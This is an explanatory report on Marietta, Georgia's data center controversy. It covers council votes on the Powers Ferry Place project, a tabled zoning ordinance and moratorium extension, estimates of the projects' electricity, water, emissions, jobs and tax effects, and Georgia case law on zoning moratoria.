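Shelia Edwards, a Democrat then running for the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, questioned whether the council had "zero tools" to delay the project further. The council had already tabled the case once, and nothing in the coverage suggests it faced a deadline in August. The council may have worried about the legal risk of holding up a company that had applied before the moratorium. Members could also reasonably have thought the stipulations dealt with the main problems, and that a small facility near an existing data center was a poor choice of project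 to oppose.

### Would the data center use city electricity?

Prime Storage's representatives gave the council two incompatible accounts. In July, Chuck Clay said that Marietta's utility had power to sell, that the company was ready to buy it, and that the council only had to "flip the switch, and generate millions of dollars for this city". In August, Huff said that the company would accept a stipulation that the data center not connect to the city's water and electricity systems.

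If the council had accepted Huff's offer, the city would have lost the electricity sales that Clay had presented as a major benefit. The company would also have needed another source for up to 18 MW. It could have tried to buy from a different utility or generated power on site. On-site generation would have made noise a far more serious concern, because emergency generators might have had to run all the time.

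The best explanation is that Clay described the company's plan and Huff later offered a concession to people worried about rates and water. East Cobb News does not list Huff's offer among the conditions the council adopted. City staff had also identified Marietta Power as the utility for the site, and Huff had said in July that the company would pay market rates for its electricity. So the data center will probably buy power from the city, unless the full text of the motion includes Huff's offer.

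Huff may have been offering less on water than it seemed. In July the company's representatives had said that the cooling system would recirculate its water without connecting to the city's plumbing. He may have been repeating that point, since the offices would presumably still need ordinary water and sewer service.

### What has happened since

After the vote, WSB-TV reported that it was unclear when construction would begin. As of 5 December 2026, there were no published reports of a building permit for the data center, a lawsuit over the rezoning or construction work.

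## What would the tabled zoning ordinance have changed, and why was it set aside?

The draft ordinance would have allowed data centers only on heavy industrial land and only with a special land use permit. It came with a proposal to end the moratorium, so adopting both would have let developers apply again under stricter rules. On 12 November the council tabled the draft and extended the moratorium instead. Members said they wanted more time and more public input. News coverage quotes no member objecting to the rules themselves.

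### What was in the draft

Public descriptions of the draft are short. On the morning of the meeting, 95.5 WSB reported the heavy industrial limit and the permit requirement. After the vote, WSB-TV described a change to the zoning code on industrial uses and special land use permits, which fits the first account. Neither outlet quoted the text or mentioned a staff memo, and several important details are therefore unknown:

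- how the draft defined a data center, and whether a server room inside a hospital or office building would count;
- whether small facilities faced the same rules as large ones;
- whether it set a minimum distance from homes, schools or churches;
- whether it limited noise, building height, or water and electricity use;
- how it treated existing data centers that wanted to expand.

The planning commission's view is also missing from the coverage. The commission's duties include reviewing zoning ordinances and recommending them for adoption, according to the City of Marietta's *Planning Commission* page. Proposals usually reach the council with the commission's recommendation and a public hearing, as did a code amendment on future land use listed in Cobb County Courier's *Marietta City Council agenda for Wed. Jan 14* (2026). There should be a similar recommendation on the data center draft,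 unless the draft reached the council before the commission finished reviewing it.

Mayor Steve Tumlin's comments suggest that the draft defined data centers and perhaps set a size threshold. "We just want to define it, so we can move on," he told 95.5 WSB. He also said that "if there was a big one" it would need a special land use permit. Smaller data centers on heavy industrial land might therefore not need one, but the station reported the requirement without that exception.

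The difference could be large. Tumlin says the city's utility cannot support a project above 20 MW, so if the draft required a permit only above that size, no realistic project would need one. A 5 MW threshold would cover a project like the one at Powers Ferry Place.

### How the two limits would work together

The ordinance would let developers apply for a data center permit only on land zoned heavy industrial. An owner of commercial or light industrial land would first have to persuade the council to rezone it, however quiet or well designed the project was.

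The permit would fix a weakness in how the city handled Bells Ferry Road, where the council's rezoning vote in June 2025 may have been its only real chance to refuse a data center. At the rezoning stage, a developer may not have chosen its equipment or agreed on terms for electricity. Before granting a permit, the council could require noise studies and cooling specifications.

Tumlin said that developers would need to show the council that a project "won't endanger any adjacent residential living", and counted hotels as residential. If the ordinance were worded that way, developers would bear the burden of proof, and missing information would be a reason to refuse a project. This would have mattered at Powers Ferry Place, which the council approved even though city staff lacked basic technical information.

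But how strict the permit was in practice would depend on the council. Tumlin thought the council's discretion "probably would make it harder for one to pass". That is a fair prediction about a skeptical council, but one that liked a project could still approve it. Residents who had watched the 5–2 vote in August had reason to want fixed limits on noise and distance as well, because those apply whoever is in office.

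### How much land would qualify?

Neither the city's statements nor the news coverage gives the acreage of Marietta's heavy industrial land. A reliable estimate would require measuring the heavy industrial parcels on the city's zoning map, then excluding those that are too small, too close to homes or too far from a suitable electrical connection. Many of the rest probably already have businesses on them, and the owners may not want to sell.

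Even if Marietta has very little heavy industrial land, it might have room for a data center or two, because the projects it can power are small. A developer with a plan like Prime Storage's would need one suitable building, not another 31-acre tract like Bells Ferry Road.

Residents care more about what lies next to the land. Tumlin called the draft "a good clear way to say" that the city did not want data centers near schools or churches. It would be clear if it set a distance, such as 500 feet. If it relied on the zoning category alone, the protection would depend on how well earlier councils had separated industry from other uses. The location rule would then not protect a house across the street from a heavy industrial parcel, and its owners would have to rely on the council to refuse the permit.

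### Would the two disputed projects have qualified?

Neither site had heavy industrial zoning. The table shows what each developer would need if it applied today without an exemption or existing approval, assuming the permit requirement covers data centers of every size.

| Site | Zoning | Under the current code, without a pause | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bells Ferry Road | Light industrial | No further rezoning | Rezoning to heavy industrial, then a permit |
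| Powers Ferry Place before August 2026 | CRC | Rezoning to add the use | Rezoning to heavy industrial, then a permit |
| A site with heavy industrial zoning | Heavy industrial | Unclear, since the code does not define data centers | A permit |

The extra rezoning would be a serious obstacle at Bells Ferry Road. Marietta's zoning code requires the planning and zoning director to report on whether a proposed map change would permit a use that suits the surrounding property, and townhomes stand next to this site. The January agenda also included a plan, recommended by the planning commission, to designate four lots farther along the road, at numbers 1567 to 1611, for medium-density housing. Heavy industrial zoning could also open the 31 acres to other intensive uses if the data center were never built, unless the council ruled them out with stipulations.

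Powers Ferry Place would have been at least as difficult. Staff thought a data center was too industrial for the area even if the land stayed commercial, so they would probably not have welcomed a heavy industrial category there. The project would also have had trouble meeting Tumlin's test for nearby homes and hotels. The staff analysis, quoted in East Cobb News' *Marietta to hear data center proposal off Delk Road*, cited the apartments to the northeast and the inn to the south as reasons to look carefully at noise, lighting, screening and equipment placement.

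At Powers Ferry Place, however, the council kept the CRC zoning and added a data center as a permitted use. Unless the new ordinance ruled this out, another commercial owner could ask for the same treatment and avoid the heavy industrial category. The council would still have to agree, but it could allow exceptions case by case.

### The draft might have done more about Bells Ferry Road

If the draft had removed data centers from the light industrial category, it could have taken away the permission that the Bells Ferry Road site gained in 2025 without the council rezoning the land. Diana Martin and other neighbors asked for something close to this in June.

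The tabled ordinance might not have worked, because the draft could have included its own exemption for the site, and the owner could have claimed a vested right to the 2025 rules. But there was no active project or electricity agreement, which made it a relatively good time to change the rules.

The extension chosen in November blocks new applications elsewhere in the city but probably leaves the Bells Ferry Road site exempt, while the draft would have allowed applications elsewhere and might have blocked the Bells Ferry Road site. A resident who cared mainly about that site had a reason to prefer the draft, or at least to ask how it would affect the site. None of the speakers quoted after the meeting raised this point, perhaps because few of them had seen the text.

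The draft would probably have changed little for Prime Storage. The council had already approved its data center, and cities usually let a lawful use continue after the rules change. The company might have needed new permission to expand, depending on the wording.

### The case for replacing the pause with permanent rules

Tumlin mainly argued that the city could not power the very large data centers that people feared, so it should define the use, restrict it and "move on". Permanent rules also do not expire, an advantage Tumlin did not mention in the published interview.

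Chuck Clay, an attorney for Prime Storage, the one developer with an approved project, also supported the draft, or at least did not oppose it. He hoped it would "alleviate fears, whether grounded or ungrounded" and give people confidence that the company's project would improve the community. Clay added that the project would not affect the water supply and would help the city by buying power at the highest rate the city could charge. His remark about power suggests that Prime Storage still expects to use city electricity, even though its other attorney offered in August to stay off the municipal system.

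Clay's response barely addresses how the draft would affect other developers. Prime Storage already had its approval and had agreed not to build at its other Marietta properties, so new limits would hardly restrict it and might even protect it from competitors who wanted to convert commercial buildings nearby. The owner of the Bells Ferry Road site had more to lose, but 95.5 WSB did not report the owner's view.

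### Why opponents could prefer a pause to stricter rules

For someone who wants no more data centers in Marietta, the moratorium is stronger than the draft ordinance. The draft would have made approval harder but still let some applications through, while the moratorium stops the city from considering any new application it covers.

Other residents might accept a data center under good rules but doubt that these rules were good enough. Accepting the ordinance would have meant giving up the pause, and the news coverage did not explain the ordinance's noise and distance standards, if it had any. Keeping the pause and asking for a better draft was safer. They also had little to lose by waiting, since nobody had reported another data center proposal that the city would miss out on.

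As a compromise, the council could have adopted the new rules and kept the pause for a few more months. The city would then have had better rules in place if the pause ended early. The coverage doesn't include the council's reasons for not doing this. Perhaps members thought the draft needed too much work, or that a long pause would be harder to defend once the rules were finished. They may also have wanted to avoid adopting anything that night in front of residents complaining about a lack of consultation.

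DeKalb County's commissioners rejected rules of this kind outright in June, according to the county's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*. Marietta's council tabled its draft instead, and so avoided taking a position on it.

### What residents and members said about trust

After the vote, 95.5 WSB reported that the council had "reversed course" after hearing residents' concerns about data centers and about how the city had handled the discussions. The council had not adopted the earlier proposal, so it had no decision to reverse, but the change was still substantial. That morning, the council was expected to vote to end the pause seven weeks early, but after the vote that night the pause had another year to run.

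Earlier in the year, people had complained about redacted pages and poor notice. The resident who told members "Y'all need to do the outreach" instead wanted the city to seek out opinions before it settled on a policy. Public comment at a council meeting doesn't do that, because staff have usually written a proposal by then and members may have only minutes to think about what they hear.

JoAnne Cheek, the neighbor who found the notice for the Bells Ferry Road rezoning inadequate, told WSB-TV, "I want to be heard." When protesters said in June that the city had not listened to neighbors, council members pointed to past town halls about regulating data centers, the station reported. Those meetings could have informed the draft ordinance, but if staff wrote it later, they could not have shown residents what was in it.

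The council member who raised public trust seemed to accept part of the criticism, saying that people who feel unrepresented react this way "whether or not those decisions are positive or negative for them". That applies here because the draft would have been stricter than the existing code but could still have angered opponents if the council had used it to end the pause without consulting them.

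Distrust of data center deals also extended beyond Marietta. WSB-TV had uncovered nondisclosure agreements between technology companies and local governments in Georgia that kept information about large data centers from the public. The station did not link Marietta to any of these agreements. The city may have had an ordinary reason for the redactions in the Powers Ferry Place file, but without an explanation, residents could easily suspect similar secrecy.

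### Did elections influence the vote?

Data centers had become a political issue in Marietta well before November. East Cobb News wrote that Sam Foster, a recent Kennesaw State University graduate who opposed the Bells Ferry Road project, had "nearly toppled" Tumlin in the 2025 mayoral election. Michelle Schreiner, a Democrat running against Republican state representative Sharon Cooper, made the site a 2026 campaign issue and supported a temporary moratorium on large data centers. In August, opponents chanted after the Powers Ferry Place approval that voters should remove the council.

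Members could reasonably worry about this, but the mayor's narrow win is weak evidence that electoral concerns caused the November vote. Tumlin, who had the close race, was the one publicly arguing for replacing the pause with permanent rules. The seven members who voted for the extension represent separate wards, where opinion may differ from that of the city as a whole. The coverage also does not show that data centers were an issue in the 2025 mayoral race, which took place months before the protests began.

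The date of the next city election is also uncertain. Opponents have talked about 2027, and Georgia cities generally hold their elections in odd-numbered years. But Marietta elected its mayor in 2025, and a four-year term would put the next regular mayoral race in 2029. Voters could still choose council members in 2027 if the wards follow a different cycle from the mayor's, but it is unclear from the news coverage whether they do.

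If there is a council election in 2027, it would normally fall on 2 November, about eight weeks before the pause expires. Candidates would have to say what they wanted to follow the pause, and current members could delay a difficult vote until after the election. If there is no election that year, the members who tabled the draft will probably also decide what replaces the pause, with less immediate pressure from voters.

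Electoral pressure could plausibly have influenced members in addition to the reasons they gave, but none has acknowledged it. Assuming the council's membership had not changed since August, the unanimous vote included all five members who had approved the Powers Ferry Place project. They could have thought that one small project was acceptable but that the city needed better rules before considering another, so the vote does not show that the whole council had come to oppose data centers.

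Missing information was another reason to wait. In July, 95.5 WSB had described Marietta as joining other local governments that paused development to review its potential impacts and their zoning policies. The draft dealt with zoning, but the city does not appear to have announced a finished study of noise, water, electricity or health effects. Members who wanted that information before adopting permanent rules therefore did not yet have it.

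### What can happen to the draft now

The council can bring the same ordinance back, amend it or leave it tabled. The news reports give no date for its return, so a member or city staff may need to put it on an agenda again. The council could also adopt the new zoning rules without ending the moratorium, since the reported terms of the extension don't require it to do both at once.

Small changes might need only another council vote. A substantially different ordinance would probably have to go back through the planning commission and a public hearing, where residents could comment on the actual text. The most useful additions would be a definition that covers small facilities, a set distance from homes, and noise limits that apply when several generators run together. The council should also decide whether an owner can still ask to add a data center to commercial zoning, as Prime Storage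 did.

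## What would data centers mean for Marietta's electricity, water, air and jobs?

At full power, the 18 MW data center at Powers Ferry Place would use more than twice as much electricity as Marietta Power's largest customer does now. It could raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on the terms of its power contract. Its effects on local water and air should be small if the company cools it as described and runs the generators only as backup. It would probably employ at most about ten people, and the forecast of 1,500 jobs depends on other companies moving to the area.

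### Who owns Marietta Power, and who supplies it?

Marietta created an electric utility in 1906, according to the city's *Power* page. The Board of Lights and Water runs it along with the water and sewer systems. The city's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2025) lists Mayor Steve Tumlin as the board's chair and council member Cheryl Richardson as a member.

Marietta Power buys electricity from MEAG Power, the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia, which supplies city-owned utilities around the state. MEAG owns generating capacity and has a share in a 17,800-mile transmission network. A MEAG Power overview from about 2024 lists Tumlin as a board member too.

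In the year to June 2025, Marietta Power had 47,576 customers and sold 986,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, an average of about 113 MW. Sales were 3% lower than in 2016.

Peak demand matters more than average demand when a utility plans its equipment. MEAG Power reports that it delivered 11.0 million MWh in 2021 and had a peak of 1,985 MW, so its average demand was 63% of its peak. At the same ratio, Marietta's peak would be roughly 180 MW. The true figure could be higher, because demand in one city usually varies more than the combined demand of many cities.

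### The city profits from selling power

Electric service brought in $114.8 million in fiscal 2025 and cost $97.1 million, leaving a surplus of $17.7 million. Much of the utility's surplus goes to the general fund, which pays for police, firefighters and parks. The City of Marietta's *FY2026 Budget Summary* (2025) includes a $15.5 million transfer from the Board of Lights and Water, or 19.7% of the general fund. General property taxes bring in slightly more, at $18.3 million. The transfer also includes money from water and sewer service.

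The city therefore has a financial interest in some of the zoning cases it decides. A data center that buys from Marietta Power could help pay for city services, and the mayor who presides over the council also chairs the board that would sell the power. These ties don't necessarily determine how someone votes, since Richardson sat on the utility's board and still voted against Prime Storage.

Voters' next regular chance to judge how the city handles these two roles should come in 2029. The last election was in 2025, and the mayor and council members serve concurrent four-year terms, according to the city's financial report. East Cobb News gave the next election year as 2027, which appears to be an error.

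### How much electricity is 18 MW?

A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center drawing 18 MW all year would use:

18 MW × 8,760 hours = 157,680 MWh

That equals 16% of Marietta Power's sales in fiscal 2025. Wellstar's hospital, the utility's largest customer, used 71,788 MWh.

Energy-Storage.news' *Georgia Power agrees electric bill deal with regulators* puts the average residential customer's use at 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. At that rate, the data center would use as much electricity as 13,140 homes. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District (2026) estimates that 1 MW can supply 650 homes, which would make the equivalent 11,700 homes.

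The table applies the same calculation to the larger amounts once discussed for Bells Ferry Road.

| Power draw | Energy in a full year | Compared with fiscal 2025 sales | Compared with estimated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 MW | 157,680 MWh | 16% | 10% |
| 60 MW | 525,600 MWh | 53% | 33% |
| 100 MW | 876,000 MWh | 89% | 56% |

These are upper limits, and actual use could be far lower. Prime Storage's project would start at 12 MW, and data centers often take years to fill with customers. American Tower, the utility's third-largest customer, used 20,567 MWh in fiscal 2025, an average of 2.3 MW. The city classes the account only as "commercial", but American Tower owns data centers as well as cell towers, and a few towers would not use that much electricity, so the account may well be for the existing data center next to the Prime Storage site. If it is, that data center, which is reportedly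 larger than the one Prime Storage plans, is using only a small part of its capacity.

### Is 20 MW really the limit?

Tumlin dismissed a 250 to 500 MW project in the November interview with 95.5 WSB. His dismissal is easy to accept, since even 250 MW would exceed the estimated peak demand of the whole city system.

His 20 MW ceiling is harder to reconcile with the 100 MW proposal and the 60 MW talks for Bells Ferry Road that East Cobb News reported in June. Those talks would have made little sense if the utility could never supply more than 20 MW to one site.

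New equipment probably explains much of the difference. The Bells Ferry Road plan included a substation, and Hoodline reported that developers and city staff expected the project to need major utility upgrades. Such upgrades can let a city utility serve a much larger customer. MEAG Power's *Project Scope Document* (2025) describes a plan for the city of Lawrenceville to supply a 300 MW site near Lula, Georgia, through a new substation with four large transformers. The work would cost $59.4 million, of which the customer would pay $52.0 million, and would take 36 to 48 months after the customer deposited the money.

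So Tumlin may have meant that Marietta Power can supply about 20 MW to one site with its present equipment. He did not explain the figure in the interview, however, and he could have meant a limit on the power available from MEAG. In 2021 MEAG had 2,069 MW of generating capacity, only 84 MW more than its peak demand. Two new reactors at Plant Vogtle, which MEAG partly owns, have started up since then. But MEAG Power says engineers for the shared transmission network expect more than 9,000 MW of new demand, which would require over 2,000 miles of new, rebuilt or upgraded lines within a decade.

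Twenty megawatts is not necessarily a permanent cap. A developer willing to pay for a substation and wait several years might be able to get more power, unless the city writes a limit into its rules.

### Marietta Power has a data center customer outside the city

The utility is already preparing to supply at least one new data center. The city's financial report says one would come online in fiscal 2026 and records $4.0 million in developer contributions toward a substation in fiscal 2025.

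Two AI-generated summaries of public meetings add details. According to Citizen Portal's *Marietta utility board moves $1.04 million advance from data center* (2025), the customer had paid in advance for transformer work, after which the site could draw up to 24 MW. Citizen Portal's *Marietta council accepts $28 million utility prepayment, approves BLW budget amendment* (2025) places the data center in South Fulton, a city southwest of Atlanta, and reports Tumlin as saying that the customer paid $28 million in advance for the substation. Such summaries can contain mistakes, and the second headline seems to confuse the $28 million the mayor mentioned with the smaller sum the council was voting on. However, the city's own report supports the general account.

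Marietta can sell power that far away because Georgia lets some large customers choose their supplier. According to the City of Marietta's *Commercial Customers* page, any supplier may serve a new customer outside municipal limits if its connected load is at least 900 kilowatts (0.9 MW). The shared transmission network makes these distant sales practical.

If the summary is right about the 24 MW, Marietta Power has already agreed to equipment for a site above Tumlin's ceiling. That agreement would also keep the city involved with data centers despite the moratorium. The moratorium controls applications to use land in Marietta, but the utility can keep selling electricity to data centers elsewhere, with both the profits and the financial risks.

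The same law may matter at Powers Ferry Place. In areas that a city annexed after 29 March 1973, a new customer of this size can choose any supplier that owns lines in the city. If the site is in such an area, Prime Storage could choose another supplier and keep its August offer to stay off the municipal system. Marietta would then lose the sales but avoid the cost of serving the data center.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

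A utility has to pay for poles, wires and staff however much electricity it sells. A new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing these costs if it pays at least the extra cost of serving it. If it pays less, the other customers make up the difference.

For the price of power, the effect on other customers' rates is:

added sales × (added cost per kilowatt-hour − price per kilowatt-hour) ÷ existing sales

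At full power, Powers Ferry Place would increase Marietta Power's electricity sales by 16 percent. If the utility charged one cent per kilowatt-hour less than the added cost of supplying that power, it would lose about $1.6 million a year. Recovering the loss from other customers would raise their rates by 0.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $19 a year for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

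If the utility instead charged one cent above the added cost, it would gain the same $1.6 million. The city could use that money to hold down rates or transfer it to the general fund. The amount equals about 2% of the $80.9 million general fund proposed for fiscal 2027, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Marietta sets public hearings on $433.2 million FY2027 proposed budget* (2026).

Prime Storage's attorney Chuck Clay has stressed that the project would pay the city's highest rate, but that doesn't guarantee the city a profit. The city budgeted $67.7 million for wholesale electricity in fiscal 2026, or around 6.9 cents for each kilowatt-hour it sold the year before. Extra power for a new customer may cost more than that average, especially on hot afternoons when demand is near its peak.

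In July, Clay predicted "millions of dollars" for the city. To earn even $2 million a year from an 18 MW data center running at full power all year, the city would need a profit of about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 3% markup, like the one reportedly set for Bells Ferry Road, would earn only about $330,000 a year at a market price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Equipment is a separate risk. If Marietta Power had borrowed $28 million for a substation and the customer it was meant to serve had then left, the debt would have come to almost $590 for each of the utility's electric customers. Having the customer pay in advance avoids this, but a utility still needs a minimum payment or some other guarantee to cover long-term commitments to buy power.

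### What the evidence from Georgia can show

Some recent Georgia contracts address these risks. For a planned data center in Hampton, south of Atlanta, Equinix agreed to pay up front for a substation and two transmission lines. It also signed a 20-year "take-or-pay" style contract with the local electric cooperative that requires it to cover the full cost of serving the demand it contracted for. These terms are as Equinix describes them, but they would protect other customers better than a prepaid substation alone.

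In December 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) announced approval of 9,885 MW of new supply for Georgia Power, the state's main private utility, mostly to serve data centers and other large customers. The commission said that serving them would not raise current customers' rates. Under the deal, Georgia Power also promised savings of at least $8.50 a month for an average household.

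These are forecasts, and they depend on the new customers arriving and paying as expected. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power, PSC staff strike deal to allow historic data center expansion* (2025) pointed out that certifying the new plants also makes it possible to charge customers for them later.

A 2026 contract to supply OpenAI with 3,200 MW in Effingham County has similar protections. OpenAI will pay for the infrastructure, and Georgia Power can cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW when demand peaks, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. The utility's own estimate is that its large contracts will add $950 million a year in revenue.

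None of these promises covers Marietta Power's customers, because the city sets its own rates. According to a City of Marietta announcement, the city did not raise electric rates for 2026, had avoided increases in 12 of the previous 13 years, and ranked second lowest in the state's survey of residential bills. But that record mostly predates its new data center customer, so it is a poor guide to how several such customers would affect rates.

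Regional data center growth could make transmission or wholesale power more expensive, which could raise Marietta customers' bills even if the city never gets another data center. Metro Atlanta absorbed 705.8 MW of new data center capacity in 2024, up 76% from the year before, according to the Georgia Municipal Association's *Meeting Focuses on Georgia's Data Center Growth* (2025). The Prime Storage project is less than 3% of that amount.

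### Opponents often rely on evidence from larger sites

Hoodline reported that opponents of the Bells Ferry Road project cited state audits and peer-reviewed studies on pollution and strain on the grid. Even sound studies of this kind may not apply well to a project as small as Prime Storage's at Powers Ferry Place. The regional water district calls a data center of about 50 MW "small" and notes that proposals can now exceed 1,000 MW. Prime Storage's project is about a third the size of that "small" data center and less than 2% the size of a 1,000 MW one.

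Scaling the results down works better for some effects than for others. Electricity use and heat are roughly proportional to power, but staffing is not, because even a small site may need somebody on duty all night. Exhaust depends on how long the generators run. Its effect on neighbors depends on how close they live, so a small data center beside apartments could bother more people than a large one in a field.

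### Water

Clay says the project will not affect the area's water supply. Opponents warned in press releases before the August vote that data centers use public water. Who is right depends mainly on how the building is cooled.

Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same fluid through the equipment, but its water use depends on how the heat leaves the building. A system that blows outside air across the pipes with fans needs very little new water after it is filled, while one that uses a cooling tower evaporates water all day. Prime Storage's application described closed-loop *air* cooling, which suggests fans, but the company had given city staff no water figure.

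A simple calculation gives the scale of the worst case. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.43 megajoules of heat, and 1 MW of equipment produces 86,400 megajoules a day. Removing all of that by evaporation would take about 9,400 gallons. For 18 MW:

18 × 9,400 gallons ≈ 169,000 gallons a day

Marietta sold 2,556 million gallons of water in fiscal 2025, about 7 million a day, so this amount would be 2.4% of its sales. Actual use would be somewhat higher because cooling towers also drain some water to stop minerals from building up. That would be a large new customer, but it would not exhaust the city's supply. If fans were used instead of evaporation, water use should be close to zero apart from ordinary use in the offices.

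By the same arithmetic, a 10 MW data center could evaporate only about 94,000 gallons of water a day. Savannah wrote in its own moratorium ordinance that large data centers, which it defined as those of 10 MW or more, often need "millions of gallons of water daily". Using even one million gallons a day would take a site of more than 100 MW, or somewhat less if the drained water is counted. Savannah's claim can be true of the biggest campuses but not of a project like Prime Storage's.

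The concern was more serious at Bells Ferry Road, where a 108 MW campus cooled entirely by evaporation would use about a million gallons of water a day, 14% of what Marietta sells. The reported requirement for closed-loop cooling there is therefore important, and the city should also specify the outdoor part of the system.

Water bills may rise whatever happens to either project. Marietta's wholesale supplier recommended planning for increases of 5% a year through 2029, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the December 2025 council session.

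### Exhaust from backup generators

Local air pollution from data centers comes mainly from backup generators, which usually burn diesel and emit soot and nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The servers give off heat but no exhaust. East Cobb News reported that opponents' press releases in August warned of "toxic data centers".

The California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center* document describes an 80 MW facility with 33 diesel generators. At the same ratio, an 18 MW site would have seven or eight, though Prime Storage could choose fewer, larger machines.

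The generators' emissions depend far more on how many hours they run than on how many generators there are. If they supply the full 18 MW and emit 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable figure for large diesel engines without modern exhaust treatment, they would produce about 240 pounds an hour. That would total about 3 tons a year if they ran for 24 hours, for tests and power failures, and more than 1,000 tons if they ran all year.

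Prime Storage attorney Parks Huff said the data center next door seldom runs several generators at once, so it appears to be near the low end. If the new generators were used similarly, they would add little to pollution across the Atlanta region. People in the nearby apartments could still breathe noticeable fumes during a test, but predicting whether they would requires modeling the exhaust stacks, buildings and wind. The city could reduce their exposure by requiring cleaner engines and limiting tests to certain hours.

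Continuous generation on site would change this assessment completely. A company doing this would probably use natural gas, which burns more cleanly than diesel, but neighbors would be exposed to exhaust every day. The city therefore can't judge the effect on air quality until it knows where Prime Storage will get its power.

### Would the project create 1,500 jobs?

Prime Storage's chief executive, Robert Moser, expects businesses to move to the area to be close to the data center, East Cobb News reported. He forecasts 1,500 jobs at nearly 50 companies over ten years, or about 30 per company. Almost none of those jobs would be in the data center.

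Moser was in effect predicting that a half-acre server hall would bring Marietta about as many jobs as its fourth-largest employer, the construction company C.W. Matthews. The company has 1,477 workers, about 4% of all jobs in the city.

East Cobb News reported no study behind the estimate. A good study would compare business growth around similar small data centers with growth in comparable places that had none. Marietta could start with the existing data center on Powers Ferry Place. If companies move to be near such facilities, it should have attracted some by now, and Prime Storage could name them. Without that evidence, the estimate deserves very little weight, because businesses can use a data center from miles away, and the slight delay in sending data that far rarely gives them a reason to move.

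Estimates of direct employment vary much less. The Bells Ferry Road developer promised 40 jobs, while the petition *Stop the data center in Marietta GA* estimated 20 to 50. If jobs scale with power, 40 jobs at 108 MW would mean about seven at 18 MW. Keeping one person on site at all hours takes four or five full-time workers, so a total of five to ten seems reasonable. Construction would employ more people, but only temporarily.

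### How much tax would a data center pay?

Property tax is the most dependable benefit to local government. In Marietta the combined rate for the city, county and schools is 31.122 mills, or $31.12 for each $1,000 of assessed value. Georgia assesses property at 40% of its market value, so $100 million in buildings and equipment would bring in:

$100 million × 0.40 × 0.031122 ≈ $1.24 million a year

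Most of this revenue would go to the schools and the county rather than the city. Marietta's budget includes $86.1 million in property taxes for the schools, roughly three times what the city collects for itself. Revenue would fall as the servers aged, unless the company kept replacing them.

The promised payment of more than $70 million from Bells Ferry Road would require property worth an average of about $280 million if spread over 20 years, or about $560 million if spread over ten. Large data centers commonly cost around $10 million per MW to build, before the servers, so either value is possible for the original campus. A project a sixth of the size should pay roughly a sixth as much.

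Tax breaks can reduce the benefit. JLARC (2024), the research agency of Virginia's legislature, found that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers saved companies $928.6 million in fiscal 2023. The exemption was used by companies that make up 90% of the industry, measured by power. Georgia has offered a similar exemption, but the Virginia total is a poor guide to a project like Prime Storage's. Virginia requires a data center to bring at least $150 million in investment and 50 new jobs, and an 18 MW facility with ten employees would fall well short of the jobs requirement.

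## How far does Georgia law let a city pause data center applications?

Georgia cities can pause applications while they write new rules, and Marietta's pause has a reasonable legal basis. The main uncertainty is its length of 541 days. The pauses that Georgia's appellate courts upheld in the two most relevant cases lasted about one month and four months. The legal risk is smaller than that comparison suggests, because most property owners in Marietta had no right to build a data center even before the pause.

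### Where the power comes from

Georgia's cities and counties get their zoning power directly from the state constitution. From 1957 they zoned under a state law with detailed procedures, until the 1983 Constitution replaced that arrangement, according to *An Overview Of Local Government Land Use Regulation*. The relevant clause, quoted in a Superior Court of Georgia (2025) order, lets local governments adopt plans and "exercise the power of zoning". The state legislature, the General Assembly, can still set zoning procedures.

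Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law requires a council to advertise and hold a public hearing before making a "zoning decision". The notice must normally run 15 to 45 days before the hearing. The law's stated purpose is to assure the public of due process, according to the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1405* (2022). Zoning decisions include any "final legislative action" that adopts or amends a zoning ordinance, according to the Northwest Georgia Regional Commission's *Legal Foundations of Planning and Zoning in GA* (2017).

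The ordinance Marietta tabled in November clearly fits that definition. Whether a moratorium fits is less clear, because it delays decisions without changing the zoning code.

### Does a moratorium need a public hearing?

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Georgia's *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001). A trial court struck down Roswell's sign ordinance in November 1999. The city then stopped accepting applications for signs larger than 128 square feet or taller than 12 feet until 1 January 2000, while it wrote new rules. A billboard company applied for four signs anyway, then asked a court to order the city to issue the permits. The company won at trial because the city had not given the notice the law requires for a zoning decision.

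The state supreme court reversed that ruling. The majority held that the moratorium was a "reasonable interim action" rather than a final one, so the city did not need to hold a hearing on it. The pause was temporary, covered only large signs, and responded to a court order that had left the city without valid rules. The majority also thought the public gained more from a hearing on the new sign rules, which the city held on 20 December, than it would have from one on a month's delay.

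This only partly helps Marietta. Its pause covers one use and has an end date, but it is about 18 times as long as Roswell's, and no court order forced the council to act. The November extension is especially hard to call an emergency measure, because the council had known the first pause's expiration date for four months.

Two justices rejected the majority's reasoning. Justice Benham agreed with the result but accused the majority of inventing an exemption. He argued that zoning means dividing land into districts, so a moratorium that applies equally across a whole city isn't zoning. That argument would protect a citywide pause of any length. Justice Carley dissented, arguing that the moratorium was final for anyone who wanted to build under the existing rules and that the city therefore owed them a hearing, an argument that gets stronger the longer a pause lasts.

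A local government can avoid the dispute by advertising a hearing, as Forsyth County did in 2016. On 9 August, the county adopted an emergency pause on permits for developments with small residential lots. It held an advertised hearing on 1 September and extended the pause until 7 December. Six days after the hearing, the developer E. Howard Carson applied to build on 9,000-square-foot lots. In *Carson et al. v. Brown et al* (2023), the Court of Appeals of Georgia held that the extension was valid even if the county had made mistakes in August, and that it barred the county from accepting Carson's application.

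A properly adopted extension in Marietta could therefore survive a flaw in the July vote. But the extension doesn't start until 1 January 2027, so an application filed before then would test the July moratorium itself. News coverage doesn't mention an advertised hearing before either vote. The Forsyth County ruling also offers little guidance on how long a pause may last, because Carson challenged the county's procedure, not the pause's four-month length.

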